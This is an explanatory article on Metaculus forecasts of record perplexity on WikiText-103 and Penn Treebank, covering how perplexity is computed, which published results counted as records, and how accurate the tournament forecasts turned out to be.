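# Metaculus forecasts of record language-model perplexity on WikiText-103 and Penn Treebank

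## Perplexity, the two benchmarks and the Metaculus tournament

A language model is a computer program that reads the beginning of a text and assigns a probability to every word that could come next. Researchers have long compared these models by their perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between at each step. A lower perplexity means the model predicts the text better. Two standard benchmarks were Penn Treebank, a collection of English newspaper articles, and WikiText-103, a collection of English Wikipedia articles. Between 2018 and 2021, the forecasting site Metaculus asked its users how low the record, meaning the lowest published perplexity, would fall on each benchmark by a given date. Most of these questions belonged to a prize tournament called Forecasting AI Progress or to its essay contest.

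### How perplexity works

To score a model, researchers run it through the benchmark's test text one word at a time. At each step they note the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. Jozefowicz, Vinyals and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring the Limits of Language Modeling*, write perplexity as the exponential of the average negative log-probability per word:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) )

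N is the number of words in the test text and p₁ to p_N are the probabilities. (By convention the marker at the end of each sentence counts as a word too; the example here leaves it out.) Suppose the whole test text is "Prices rose again yesterday", and a model gave the four words these probabilities:

| Word | Probability | −ln p | Bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prices | 1/64 | 4.159 | 6 |
| rose | 1/4 | 1.386 | 2 |
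| again | 1/8 | 2.079 | 3 |
| yesterday | 1/2 | 0.693 | 1 |

The third column averages 2.079, so the perplexity is e to the power 2.079, or 8. A model that narrowed every word down to eight equally likely candidates would get the same score. Because the formula averages logarithms, one very low probability can raise the perplexity a lot. Had the model given "Prices" a probability of 1/1,024, the perplexity would have doubled to 16, even with the other three probabilities unchanged.

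The last column measures the same thing in bits, using logarithms to base 2. The average is 3 bits per word, and 2³ is again 8. An improvement in the record looks smaller in bits than in perplexity. On Metaculus' question page for WikiText-103, the official answers for June 2021 and January 2022 are 15.8 and 14.8. To two decimals, the records were 15.79 and 14.80, or about 3.98 and 3.89 bits per word. Perplexity therefore fell by about 6%, while bits per word fell by a little over 2%. The typical probability given to the correct next word (the geometric mean) rose from about 6.3% to 6.8%.

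The same percentage cut in perplexity saves a larger share of the bits when the starting perplexity is lower. Mikolov, Deoras and colleagues point out in *Empirical Evaluation and Combination of Advanced Language Modeling Techniques* that a 20% cut saves 4.8% of the bits from a starting perplexity of 100, but only 3.6% from 500. From 15.79, it would save about 8%. Percentage improvements on different benchmarks are therefore hard to compare, even if the texts are equally difficult.

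### Penn Treebank and WikiText-103

Penn Treebank is a corpus of English that linguists annotated by hand and described in 1993. Language modellers use its *Wall Street Journal* portion, in a version that Tomáš Mikolov and colleagues prepared around 2010. Sections 0 to 20 are for training and contain about 930,000 tokens (words and word-like markers). Sections 21 and 22 (74,000 tokens) are for tuning, and sections 23 and 24 (82,000 tokens) are for testing.

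*Pointer Sentinel Mixture Models* (Merity, Xiong and colleagues, 2016) reports that the Penn Treebank text was put in lower case, its numbers were replaced with the letter N and its punctuation was removed. Only the 10,000 most frequent words were kept. Every other word was replaced with a single "unknown" marker, which accounts for 4.8% of the tokens. The result is text like "has had to pump in $ N billion".

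Penn Treebank's great strength was that numerous researchers had used exactly the same split and vocabulary, which Mikolov and colleagues call "quite rare" in the field. A good older model, built from counts of five-word sequences, scored a perplexity of 141.2. By 2016 Merity and colleagues had lowered the record to 70.9 with a neural network. But the training text is tiny. Jozefowicz and colleagues argued that the benchmark's main difficulty is overfitting, where a model learns the quirks of its training text and does worse on anything else, and that overfitting was no longer the main obstacle in language modelling generally.

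Merity and colleagues built WikiText-103 as a more realistic replacement for Penn Treebank. They took the articles that Wikipedia's editors had rated Good or Featured, removed sections consisting mostly of lists, and kept the punctuation, capital letters and numbers. The training portion has 28,475 articles and about 103 million tokens, over a hundred times as many as Penn Treebank. The vocabulary has 267,735 entries. Only words that occur fewer than three times become "unknown", and these make up 0.4% of the tokens. Articles stay whole and in order, so a model can use a name from several paragraphs earlier to predict later words. Every WikiText-103 record is a score on the test portion, which has 60 articles and 245,569 tokens.

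Perplexities from the two benchmarks cannot be compared with each other, because some text is harder to predict and the amount of training text also affects perplexity. Mikolov and colleagues give a range from below 100 on easy tasks to over 1,000 on hard ones with little training data and a large vocabulary.

The vocabulary can change the score even when the underlying articles stay the same. When a rare surname is replaced by the "unknown" marker, the model only has to predict that some rare word comes next, which is much easier than predicting the name. If every word in the text were "unknown", any model could reach a perfect perplexity of 1. WikiText-2, a smaller dataset in the same family, has the same 60 test articles as WikiText-103 but a vocabulary of 33,278, so 2.6% of its tokens are "unknown", and its scores should not be treated as WikiText-103 scores. Merity and colleagues also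 ran the same design of model, with the same settings, on Penn Treebank and WikiText-2. It scored 70.9 on Penn Treebank and 80.8 on WikiText-2, but this difference does not show that the model was worse at English on WikiText-2.

This mostly suits a forecasting site. If a question names one benchmark and everyone uses that benchmark's test text and vocabulary, the answer is a single published number.

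### Forecasting a number on Metaculus

On a Metaculus question with a numeric answer, users give a probability distribution over the possible values and can revise it until the question closes. According to Metaculus, a user can combine up to five bell-like curves and set the relative weight of each. This works well for record perplexity, which can only stay the same or fall. A user can put a narrow curve on the current record, to cover the possibility that nobody publishes a better result, and a broader one below it.

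The site then marks the 25th percentile, the median and the 75th percentile of the distribution. If a user sees a one-in-four chance of a record below 15 and a one-in-four chance of one above 16, the middle half of that user's distribution runs from 15 to 16. If the user judges uncertainty well, answers should fall inside such ranges about half the time. Questions can also have open bounds. The WikiText-103 question for June 2021 had an open lower bound at 8, so users could assign some probability to a result below 8 without saying how far below.

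Metaculus combined individual forecasts in two ways. The community prediction is a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts, so it moves when opinion shifts, but a few outliers hardly affect it. The Metaculus prediction, according to Metaculus, gave more weight to users with better past performance and then "extremised" the result, pushing it towards greater confidence to correct for systematic human biases. It was meant to be more accurate than the community prediction, but on numeric questions about AI it was not reliably so. Metaculus retired it in November 2024.

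The public question pages show the community prediction, while the main published analysis of the tournament relies on the Metaculus prediction. The two predictions can differ on the same question.

### The tournament

That analysis is by Javier Prieto of Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation that paid for the forecasts. Prieto (2023) reports in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* that Open Philanthropy commissioned the forecasts in 2019, on 111 questions with horizons from six months to more than six years. The questions covered AI benchmarks, computing hardware, numbers of research papers and economic indicators. Hypermind, another forecasting site, ran the same questions in parallel.

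The tournament opened in December 2020 with $50,000 in prizes and the stated aim of collecting a large body of forecasts about AI over many time spans. Metaculus planned about 30 questions for each of three rounds. The Maximum Likelihood Round looked about 6 months ahead, the Hill Climbing Round 12 months and the Deep Learning Round 24 months. The tournament page, Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020), lists prizes of $7,000, $9,000 and $7,500 for these rounds, $20,000 for the best forecasters across all three and $6,500 for the essay contest. The top five in each category received prizes.

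Under Metaculus's published rules, entrants had two months to forecast in each round. They earned points for accuracy and for beating the crowd, averaged over the time a question was open, so an early forecast earned more than an equally good late one. To win anything, they had to forecast at least once on every question in the round, so some of the perplexity forecasts presumably came from people with no particular interest in perplexity. Entrants could not also play on Hypermind. Metaculus had final discretion over the official answer to every question, which is a substantial power when the question is about a published record, because somebody has to decide which publications qualify.

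Metaculus gave conflicting accounts of which long-range questions counted towards the prizes. It offered a prize for forecasts 24 months ahead, which would have to include questions about early 2023. But in an FAQ for the first round, it told entrants that questions extending beyond about mid-February 2022 would not count towards their performance. Taken literally, this would have left the Deep Learning Prize with no 24-month questions to judge. In a separate notice in *Forecasting AI Progress*, Metaculus instead exempted "out-of-sample" questions, those due to resolve after the judging, which it said were usually more than two years ahead. Entrants still had to answer these questions to qualify for a prize.

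The two-year questions probably did count, and the date in the FAQ was probably a mistake or an abandoned plan. Metaculus gives the tournament's end date as 1 May 2023, a few weeks after the two-year questions fell due, and it would have had little reason to wait that long if they didn't count. No Metaculus statement settles this. Under all three descriptions, forecasts for dates well past 2023 earned nothing.

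### The questions

Six questions concern the two benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Record by | Setting | Forecasters | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Penn Treebank | end of 2019 | no tournament | 33 | resolved |
| WikiText-103 | June 2021 | tournament, 6 months ahead | 63 | resolved |
| WikiText-103 | January 2022 | tournament, 12 months ahead | 44 | resolved |
| WikiText-103 | 14 February 2023 | tournament, 24 months ahead | 26 | resolved |
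| WikiText-103 | a later date, apparently 13 December 2026 | tournament, long-range | not listed separately | unresolved |
| Penn Treebank | end of 2024 | essay contest | 18 | annulled |

Metaculus puts three of the WikiText-103 dates (June 2021, January 2022 and the later one) in one group, which opened on 14 December 2020 and drew 103 forecasters. The group is scheduled to resolve on 13 December 2026, which is why the table includes the word "apparently".

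MetaculusOutlooks (2021), a Metaculus account that posted tournament questions, opened the February 2023 question on 14 February 2021 and closed it to forecasts two months later. The question's title restricted the record to models without extra training data. The same account also posted a question on a third benchmark, One Billion Word. *One Billion Word Benchmark for Measuring Progress in Statistical Language Modeling* (Chelba, Mikolov and colleagues, 2013) introduced that benchmark, which consists of about 0.8 billion words of shuffled sentences.

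Of the two Penn Treebank questions, Metaculus' *Best Penn Treebank perplexity of 2019?* is older than the tournament. The forecaster Matthew Barnett wrote the other, *What will be the best perplexity score by a language model* (Barnett, 2021), for the essay contest in September 2021, and it was about the end of 2024. Metaculus later annulled that question, closing it without an answer or a score. Prieto counted 69 unambiguously resolved questions in the tournament by June 2023, none of them about Penn Treebank. Any evidence about forecasting perplexity in the tournament's overall results therefore comes from questions on WikiText-103 and One Billion Word.

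## Deciding which result counts as the record

On 14 January 2022, the record perplexity on WikiText-103 was 2.4, 10.81 or 14.80, depending on which published results were accepted. Metaculus chose 14.80. Whoever resolves a question like this has to pick a source of results and check which papers came out in time. They also have to decide whether a model may use extra training data, whether it may keep learning from the test text during the test, and what to do if its training data contains copies of that text.

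The obvious source was Papers with Code, a website that collected published results in a public leaderboard for each benchmark. OpenCodePapers has an archived copy of the WikiText-103 leaderboard with a date for each paper, so readers can work out the record on any day. Megatron-LM, a model with 8.3 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), led from September 2019. RETRO, which looks up similar passages in a huge database, overtook it in December 2021. Both used far more text than the benchmark supplies. The best listed models that used only the supplied text were versions of kNN-LM, with 247 million parameters.

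| Rule | 14 June 2021 | 14 January 2022 | 14 February 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Archived leaderboard, any training data | 10.81 (Megatron-LM) | 2.4 (RETRO) | 2.4 (RETRO) |
| The same, leaving out RETRO | 10.81 (Megatron-LM) | 10.81 (Megatron-LM) | 10.6 (Hybrid H3, a newer model) |
| Archived leaderboard, no extra training data | 15.79 (kNN-LM) | 15.79 (kNN-LM) | 15.5 (kNN-LM, improved) |
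| Official answer | 15.79 | 14.80 | 14.80 |

Whether extra training data is allowed changes the June 2021 answer by five points. Under the rule Metaculus applied, the record improved by only one point over the next 20 months. A forecaster who assumed the wrong rule would have missed by much more than one who misjudged the pace of research.

### The restriction on training data

The title of the Metaculus question group for June 2021 and January 2022 doesn't mention the training restriction, though the February 2023 question's title does. Prieto noted that the fine print restricted how eligible models could be trained, which confused forecasters. They struggled to find reliable information because Papers with Code listed models that broke the rule. Prieto's note is the source for the rule on these two dates, but it doesn't quote the wording. The official answers are consistent with such a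 rule, because 15.79 could not have been the June 2021 record if Megatron-LM's 10.81 had counted.

There is a good case for limiting models to the supplied training text. If every model learns from the same 103 million tokens, a lower perplexity reflects a better method rather than more training text. The rule also prevents most contamination, since a model that sees only this text can't have memorised the test articles from elsewhere on the web. But the answer then doesn't track the best models of the day.

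Forecasters could not rely on the leaderboard's extra-data labels to identify eligible models, at least if its labels in 2021 were like the ones that survive. Papers With Code 2, a community site that uses the archived data, has a column for extra data in its table *Language Modelling on WikiText-103*. The table marks BERT-Large-CAS "No", although that model is built on Google's BERT, which had already learned from a large body of other text. The site's Penn Treebank table marks the same model "Yes". The WikiText-103 table also gives opposite labels to two versions of one model from the same paper.

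Another leaderboard, NLP-progress' *Language modeling*, ranks Routing Transformer first on WikiText-103, with a perplexity of 15.8, and omits kNN-LM, Megatron-LM and RETRO. A forecaster using it would have got June 2021 almost exactly right but missed the next record.

### Where 15.79 and 14.80 come from

The June 2021 answer, rounded to 15.8, could refer to either Routing Transformer or kNN-LM. Prieto's more exact figure of 15.79 matches only kNN-LM with an addition called a continuous cache. *Generalization through Memorization* (Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues) reported this result in November 2019, over a year before the question opened, so the record did not change between the question's opening and June 2021.

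kNN-LM starts with an ordinary trained model, which scores 18.65. Khandelwal and colleagues run the training text through this model once. For every position they store a list of 1,024 numbers that represents the preceding words, together with the word that actually came next. During the test, the system finds the 1,024 stored contexts most similar to the current one. Each of them votes for the word that followed it, with closer matches getting more weight. The system then mixes the votes with the model's own prediction:

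p(word) = λ × p_neighbours(word) + (1 − λ) × p_model(word)

The best λ on WikiText-103 was 0.25. If the model gives the correct word a probability of 10% and the neighbours give it 50%, the mixture gives it 20%, which reduces the loss on that word by one bit. If none of the neighbours has the correct word, its probability drops to 7.5%, which increases the loss by about 0.4 bits. The reductions outweighed the increases, especially on names, facts and near-duplicate sentences, and perplexity fell to 16.12 without further training. Adding the continuous cache, which does the same kind of lookup in the earlier part of the test document, lowered perplexity to 15.79.

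The source of 14.80 does not appear on the archived leaderboard. It is almost certainly the system in *GNN-LM* (Meng, Zong and colleagues, 2021), which reported a new record of 14.8 in October 2021. The number and the date fit, and the system uses only WikiText-103's own training text. Either the person who resolved the January 2022 question looked beyond Papers with Code, or the entry later disappeared from it.

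GNN-LM starts from the same base model design, with a perplexity of 18.7, and also retrieves 1,024 similar contexts from the training text. It keeps the words right around each of the 128 closest matches, whereas kNN-LM uses only the next word. It links these words to the current text in a graph, and a small extra neural network passes information along the links before the system makes its prediction. This lowers perplexity to 16.8, and adding kNN-LM's voting lowers it to 14.8. The system takes roughly 8 to 20 times as long to run as the base model.

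Most of the benefit comes when the training text contains good matches. Meng and colleagues found no improvement when fewer than 4 of the 1,024 retrieved contexts had the correct next word. When 137 to 462 of them did, the typical probability of the correct word rose from about 30% to 45%.

The last digit of 14.80 is probably not meaningful. Meng and colleagues report 14.8 as their headline result, but a more detailed comparison lists 14.82 for the standard setup and 14.76 for the best variant. Under a strict reading of "lowest published perplexity", the record would have been 14.76.

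Scores also depend on who runs the method. *Advancing State of the Art in Language Modeling* (2023) includes a kNN-LM that scores 14.54, better than both the original kNN-LM and GNN-LM. The paper also reports a score of 13.29 from seven models combined. These results came out in November 2023, nine months too late for the last of the three dates. If they had appeared a year earlier, kNN-LM could have broken a record from 2021, even though the method dates from 2019.

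### Megatron-LM and the unit of counting

Khandelwal and colleagues compared kNN-LM only with models trained on the standard text, and excluded Megatron-LM because it had been trained on large amounts of web text. The two are also harder to compare because WikiText-103 is divided into words, whereas Megatron-LM predicts smaller pieces and may need several steps for a rare word. *Megatron-LM* (2019) gives the length of the test text as 245,566 original tokens, or 270,329 of the model's own pieces.

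To make perplexities comparable, one divides the total negative log-probability of all the pieces by the number of original tokens, as Megatron-LM does to get 10.81. Dividing by the number of pieces instead would give about 8.7 for the same predictions. A resolver who takes a number from a paper without checking the divisor could therefore wrongly declare a new record.

### RETRO and copies of the test text

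RETRO's perplexity of 2.4 poses a different problem because it is implausibly low for unseen encyclopedia articles. Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues (2021) explain much of this themselves in *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens*.

RETRO divides a text into chunks of 64 tokens. After each chunk, it searches a database for similar chunks, and it reads these and the text that followed them while predicting what comes next. If the database holds a copy of the test article, the retrieved text contains the answer. The 2.4 on the leaderboard is for a version with 7.5 billion parameters. Borgeaud and colleagues also ran a more controlled experiment with a smaller model, which learned from WikiText-103's training text, and varied the database:

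| Database | Size (tokens) | Test perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | none | 22.96 |
| Wikipedia | 4 billion | 18.97 |
| 1% of MassiveText, a collection of web pages, books, news and code | 18 billion | 20.33 |
| 10% of MassiveText | 179 billion | 14.95 |
| C4, a collection of web pages | 174 billion | 10.23 |
| All of MassiveText | 1,792 billion | 3.92 |

Borgeaud and colleagues attribute the very low perplexity of 3.92 partly to overlap with WikiText-103 that their filters missed. They had removed the benchmark's validation and test articles from their Wikipedia data, along with any training document that closely resembled a test document. But other websites often copy Wikipedia. They found the article on the actor Daniel Radcliffe, from WikiText-103's validation set, almost word for word in the web dataset C4, and RETRO predicted it by copying.

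The table fits this explanation. Expanding the database from 1% to 10% of MassiveText cuts perplexity by about a quarter, while expanding it from 10% to 100% cuts perplexity by about three-quarters. A 10% sample would contain only about a tenth of any stray copies. C4 is about the same size as that sample but gives a much lower perplexity, so the database's contents clearly matter as well as its size.

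Copying explains only part of RETRO's advantage. Borgeaud and colleagues rescored it on only those chunks that shared fewer than eight consecutive tokens with the closest matches in the training data, and it still beat an ordinary model. They conclude that leakage accounts for a modest fraction of RETRO's gains overall. *On the Generalization Ability of Retrieval-Enhanced Transformers* (2023) gives more weight to copying. When a token completed a run of five tokens that also appeared in a retrieved passage, RETRO's average loss (the negative log-probability) was only 6% of its loss on tokens with no overlap. Some of that gap would exist anyway, because stock phrases are easy to predict. Even so, neither 3.92 nor 2.4 is a fair measure of how well RETRO predicts new text.

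Ordinary models can have the same problem on a smaller scale. OpenAI left Wikipedia pages out of the training text for GPT-2, its 2019 language model. *How much do language models copy from their training data?* (2021) reports that 12 of 1,000 twenty-word sequences checked from WikiText-103's training portion were in GPT-2's training text anyway.

The Metaculus restriction to models "not trained on extra data" made it unnecessary to rule on contamination, but only if it also excluded models that retrieve extra text. Read literally, it might allow the controlled version of RETRO, whose main network was trained on WikiText-103 and retrieved the other text from a database. The official answer of 14.80 implies that Metaculus either counted a retrieval database as extra data or never considered the question.

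### Dynamic evaluation

A model's parameters normally stay fixed during the test. With dynamic evaluation, the model predicts a stretch of the test text, is scored on it, and then adjusts its parameters to fit that text before moving on. *Dynamic Evaluation of Neural Sequence Models* (Krause, Kahembwe and colleagues, 2018) explains that this raises the probability of recurring patterns, such as a name repeated throughout an article. It reports a perplexity of 51.1 on Penn Treebank with a type of model that NLP-progress lists at 57.3 without the technique. *Dynamic Evaluation of Transformer Language Models* (Krause, Kahembwe and colleagues, 2019) reports a reduction from 18.3 to 16.4 on WikiText-103.

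The model always predicts a word before learning from it, so this isn't cheating in the obvious sense. *Generating Sequences With Recurrent Neural Networks* (2013) defends the practice as a fairer comparison with compression programs, which have no separate training and test texts and predict all their data once. Khandelwal and colleagues, however, class it as training on additional data, namely the test set. Their position is slightly awkward because their own continuous cache also draws on test text that the model has already read, although the cache doesn't change the model's parameters.

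Whether to count results that used dynamic evaluation hardly mattered for WikiText-103, because the best such result on the archived leaderboard, 16.4, was already worse than kNN-LM's. For Penn Treebank, the choice helped decide the official answer.

### The 2019 Penn Treebank question

Metaculus resolved its question on the best Penn Treebank perplexity of 2019 at 50.1. The community prediction was 39.6. Yet the archived OpenCodePapers Penn Treebank leaderboard lists lower results from that year: 31.3 for BERT-Large-CAS, 35.76 for GPT-2 and 44.9 for Mogrifier LSTM with dynamic evaluation.

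The official answer is the Mogrifier LSTM's score without dynamic evaluation. An LSTM is an older kind of neural network that reads text in order and keeps a running memory. In the Mogrifier version, the memory and the incoming word adjust each other before each step. NLP-progress lists its test score as 50.1, or 44.8 with dynamic evaluation, and *The Importance of the Current Input in Sequence Modeling* (2021) gives the same numbers. The archived leaderboard lists 44.9, apparently because it swapped the test and validation scores, and omits the 50.1 result.

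From the answer, one can infer what Metaculus left out:

| Rule | Lowest perplexity by the end of 2019 |
| --- | --- |
| Any training data | 31.3 (BERT-Large-CAS) |
| No extra training data | 44.8 (Mogrifier LSTM with dynamic evaluation) |
| Also no dynamic evaluation | 47.17 (five models combined, 2018) |
| Also only single models, or only results from 2019 | 50.1 (Mogrifier LSTM) |

The last step is needed because a combination of five models had reached 47.17 in August 2018 without extra data or dynamic evaluation. Metaculus may have excluded combined models, or it may have counted only papers from 2019, since the question's title refers to the best perplexity "of 2019". The record is 50.1 under either rule.

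Dynamic evaluation lowered perplexity more than the new model design did. *Mogrifier LSTM* (2019) reports that its design beat a standard LSTM by three to four points on Penn Treebank, with or without dynamic evaluation. Adding dynamic evaluation lowered perplexity by another 5.3 points.

Under the official rule, the community prediction of 39.6 was about 21% too low, so forecasters expected more progress than there was. If dynamic evaluation had been allowed, the prediction would have been about 12% too low. If any training data had been allowed, it would have been about 27% too high, and forecasters would have looked too cautious. How many of the 33 forecasters misjudged the research and how many misread the rule can't be determined from the community prediction alone.

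## How accurate the forecasts were

Metaculus forecasters expected the WikiText-103 record to barely change. They were right about June 2021 but wrong about January 2022 and February 2023, because GNN-LM had lowered the record from 15.79 to 14.80 in October 2021. The misses look better or worse depending on which of the site's two aggregates one uses and what one compares it with.

### The log score

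Prieto rated each forecast by its log score. This compares the probability that the forecast placed near the true answer with what an even spread over the question's range would have placed there. With logarithms to base 2:

log score = log₂ (forecast's density at the result ÷ even spread's density)

Density here means probability per point of perplexity. Suppose a question allows answers from 10 to 20, so an even spread puts 10% on each one-point interval. A forecaster puts 40% on the interval from 15 to 16 and 5% on the interval from 14 to 15. The score is log₂ (40/10), or 2, if the record is 15.5, and log₂ (5/10), or −1, if it is 14.5. If the forecaster had put only 0.1% on the interval from 14 to 15, the score for a record of 14.5 would have been −6.6.

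A forecast that scores above zero did better than the even spread, and a confident miss lowers the score sharply. In a discussion of the results, Prieto noted that a base-2 score can be read as bits of information gained over the even spread. It isn't clear which base the tournament scores use. A different base would multiply every score by the same factor, without changing their order or which ones are above zero.

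### The WikiText-103 forecasts

These are the figures Prieto used for the Metaculus prediction, the site's weighted aggregate, at the moment each question closed:

| Record by | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile | Result | Log score | Forecasters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June 2021 | 15.72 | 15.76 | 15.77 | 15.79 | 5.92 | 63 |
| January 2022 | 15.30 | 15.71 | 15.76 | 14.80 | 0.62 | 44 |
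| February 2023 | 15.35 | 15.73 | 15.76 | 14.80 | −0.16 | 26 |

The questions closed 157, 325 and 670 days before Metaculus resolved them. The median forecast for June 2021 was off by 0.03 points. If the scores use base-2 logarithms, a score of 5.92 means the forecast's probability density at the result was about 60 times that of an even spread.

The June 2021 figures are inconsistent. Prieto's data put the result at the 50th percentile of the forecast, yet 15.79 is above the listed 75th percentile of 15.77. The listed percentiles also imply a 75% chance that somebody would improve the record by at least 0.02 points within months, which forecasters who expected no change are unlikely to have believed. The most likely cause is the way the software stored or read a very narrow forecast curve. A question about WikiSQL, a benchmark for turning plain English into database queries, has the same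 problem: its result is outside the listed middle half of the forecast but supposedly at the 50th percentile, and its log score is almost identical, at 5.94. The June 2021 forecast was clearly very good, but its exact score may be wrong.

For the two later dates, the medians were only about 6% too high, but they implied improvements of 0.08 and 0.06 points, and the actual improvement was 0.99. The Metaculus prediction still gave a 12% chance of a record at or below 14.80 by January 2022, and an 18% chance by February 2023.

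The February 2023 forecast gave such a low record a higher probability but got the worse score. This can happen because the log score depends only on the probability density at the actual result. A forecaster who spreads 18% over a wide range of low values can score worse than one who concentrates 12% near the right value. The two questions may also have had different ranges, which would change the uniform distribution each forecast was compared with.

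The forecasts for these two dates are also inconsistent. If both questions use the same rule, the record perplexity in February 2023 can't be higher than in January 2022. Yet the 25th percentile and the median were both slightly higher for the later date. Individual forecasters may not have made this mistake, since different groups of people answered the two questions, which may also have closed at different times. But the extra 13 months evidently had little effect on what people expected.

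### The wider community did better

The community prediction, which doesn't give more weight to users with better records, was less confident than the Metaculus prediction. For June 2021, Metaculus shows a community median of 15.6 and a middle half from 14.99 to 15.74, which just missed the result. For January 2022, the community median was 15.33 and the middle half ran from 14.59 to 15.69, which contains the result of 14.80, unlike the middle half of the Metaculus prediction. For February 2023, the community median on the MetaculusOutlooks question was 15.5, again closer to the result than the Metaculus prediction's 15.73.

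The comparison isn't perfectly fair because Prieto recorded the Metaculus prediction when each question closed, while Metaculus may have recomputed the figures on its question pages after changing its methods. The community medians for the two later dates are also in the wrong order, with the later one about 0.2 points higher.

Still, the pattern fits what Metaculus found elsewhere. In a 2023 review of 88 resolved numeric questions about AI, Metaculus scored the whole distribution of each forecast, with lower scores being better. The community prediction scored 0.096, the Metaculus prediction 0.103 and an even spread 0.172. Discussing the review, Metaculus staff said that the community had been overconfident on its worst questions, and that "extremising" the forecasts, or pushing them towards greater confidence, had made this worse. Extremising helps when the community is underconfident.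 On WikiText-103 the community already leaned towards no change, and a more confident version of that view was wrong for two of the three dates.

### No change, or the old pace?

A forecast should be more accurate than a simple rule. The simplest rule here is that the record stays at 15.79. Another is that it keeps falling at its earlier pace, but that pace depends on the period measured. Among models without extra training data, the record fell from 18.70 in September 2018 to 18.3, then to 16.4, and then to 15.79 in November 2019. Nobody improved on it during the 13 months before the first Metaculus questions opened.

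From September 2018 to November 2019, the record fell by about 1.2% a month. If the 13 quiet months are included, the average is about 0.6% a month. The table applies both rates from December 2020 onwards and shows how far each method was from the result, in points of perplexity:

| Method | June 2021 | January 2022 | February 2023 | Average error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Metaculus prediction (median) | 0.03 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.62 |
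| Community prediction (median) | 0.19 | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.47 |
| No change from 15.79 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.66 |
| 0.6% a month | 0.58 | 0.24 | 1.38 | 0.74 |
| 1.2% a month | 1.10 | 1.31 | 3.27 | 1.89 |

The Metaculus prediction was barely more accurate than assuming no change, and the community prediction was somewhat more accurate than both. Forecasters were right not to extrapolate the rapid progress of 2018 and 2019, which would have given a very inaccurate forecast of a record perplexity of 11.5 by February 2023.

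Forecasters put too much probability on the record staying unchanged for nearly two years. In the 31 months from September 2018 to April 2021, when the February 2023 question closed, researchers improved the record three times, each time by at least 0.4 points. If improvements arrive at random at that rate, the chance of none in the next 22 months is about 12%. The Metaculus prediction put about half its probability on a record of 15.73 or higher, which in practice meant no improvement. The 12% is a crude estimate, and there were reasons to expect a slower rate, since leading developers were increasingly training on far more text than the benchmark supplied. But a forecaster would have needed very good reasons to raise the probability from 12% to 50%.

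### One Billion Word and the problem of two papers

The tournament's questions about One Billion Word, the benchmark of shuffled sentences, went much the same way. The Metaculus prediction at close was:

| Record by | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile | Result | Log score | Forecasters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January 2022 | 21.16 | 21.46 | 21.54 | 20.25 | −1.09 | 41 |
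| February 2023 | 20.42 | 21.22 | 21.51 | 20.25 | 0.82 | 36 |

Both answers match a single model, H-Transformer-1D. Papers With Code 2's *Language Modelling on One Billion Word* dates its score of 20.25 to 25 July 2021, a few months after both questions had closed. (The table labels this a validation score, meaning a score on text set aside for tuning, so it may not strictly be a test result.)

Prieto noticed that a new record had appeared a few days before the January 2022 question closed. The Metaculus prediction then had a very narrow peak around that record, while the community prediction was more spread out. Prieto thinks the top forecasters expected nothing more to happen before the deadline. The community median for January 2022 was not much better, at 21.4 on Metaculus' question page. For February 2023, Metaculus shows a community median of 21, but the middle half of the prediction,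 from 19.93 to 21.5, contained the result.

The record perplexity was lower than the middle half of the Metaculus prediction in four of the five questions. With well-calibrated forecasts, this should happen about a quarter of the time. Two papers produced all four misses, so the misses are weaker evidence of poor calibration than four independent ones would be.

The forecasts' measured accuracy depended heavily on one paper, GNN-LM. Without it, the best eligible results on the archived leaderboard would have been 15.79 in January 2022 and 15.5 in February 2023, and the Metaculus medians would have been off by only 0.08 and 0.23 points.

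The average log score depends just as heavily on one question, June 2021, for which the record did not change. The average is about 1.22 across all five questions but only about 0.05 without that one, which is hardly better than an even spread would score.

### The rest of the tournament

Prieto's analysis of all 69 resolved questions better shows whether the perplexity forecasts were typical. Prieto looked at the percentile of the forecast at which each result fell, reversing the scale for perplexity so that a high percentile always meant faster progress than expected. If forecasts are unbiased and well calibrated, these percentiles should be spread evenly from 0 to 100. Across the whole tournament, they did not differ statistically significantly from an even spread.

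Although the errors balanced overall, forecasters underestimated progress on AI benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing hardware and in the number of research papers. They also slightly overestimated the economic indicators, but by no more than chance could explain. In Prieto's data, 15 of the 32 benchmark questions had results better than the middle half of the forecast, compared with an expected 8 or so. Without the five perplexity questions, the count was 11 of 27, compared with an expected 7 or so. The pattern therefore wasn't limited to perplexity, although many of the other questions also shared a benchmark and so weren't independent.

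Forecasters were also overconfident that the records on several image benchmarks would not change. For June 2021, the middle half of the Metaculus prediction for COCO, a test of finding objects in pictures, ran from 57.32 to 57.61. About a month after the question closed, a paper beat the record, and the result was 58.70, giving the prediction a log score of −2.61. Prieto found the jump unsurprising given the longer trend. In a similar case, Prieto suspected that forecasters had become more attached to the current record as weeks passed without a new one. This would explain the WikiText-103 forecasts well, since that record had stood for more than a year.

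The average log score across the tournament was 0.701, compared with 2.17 for all resolved numeric questions on Metaculus, and about 70% of the forecasts scored above zero. Prieto concluded that Metaculus "narrowly beats chance" here, despite the prize money. Peter Mühlbacher, who worked for Metaculus, commented on Prieto's post that comparing scores at closing time was unfair because many of these questions had closed over a year before they resolved, which is unusual on the site. Prieto agreed that this would be an important caveat if the usual gap between closing and resolution was much shorter.

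Mühlbacher also pointed out that 70% is not as bad as it sounds. A perfect forecast of the sum of two dice gives totals from 5 to 9 more probability than an even spread would, and every other total less. It beats the even spread only when the total is from 5 to 9, which happens two times in three.

Prieto found no link between the log score and either the forecast horizon or the number of forecasters. On WikiText-103, the scores fell steadily as the horizon grew and the number of forecasters shrank, but three questions are too few to establish a trend. Prieto's finding doesn't rule one out either. The 95% interval for the effect of the horizon runs from −0.002 to 0.002 per day, which allows a change of about one point in either direction over the 513 days between the shortest and longest WikiText-103 horizons.

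Prieto was about 80% confident that Metaculus had underestimated benchmark progress so far, but did not assume that this would continue, because forecasters had probably learned from it. Nobody else had thoroughly checked the results. The earlier *An examination of Metaculus' resolved AI predictions* (2021) found weak, inconclusive signs that forecasters had instead expected too much progress, as they had for Penn Treebank in 2019.

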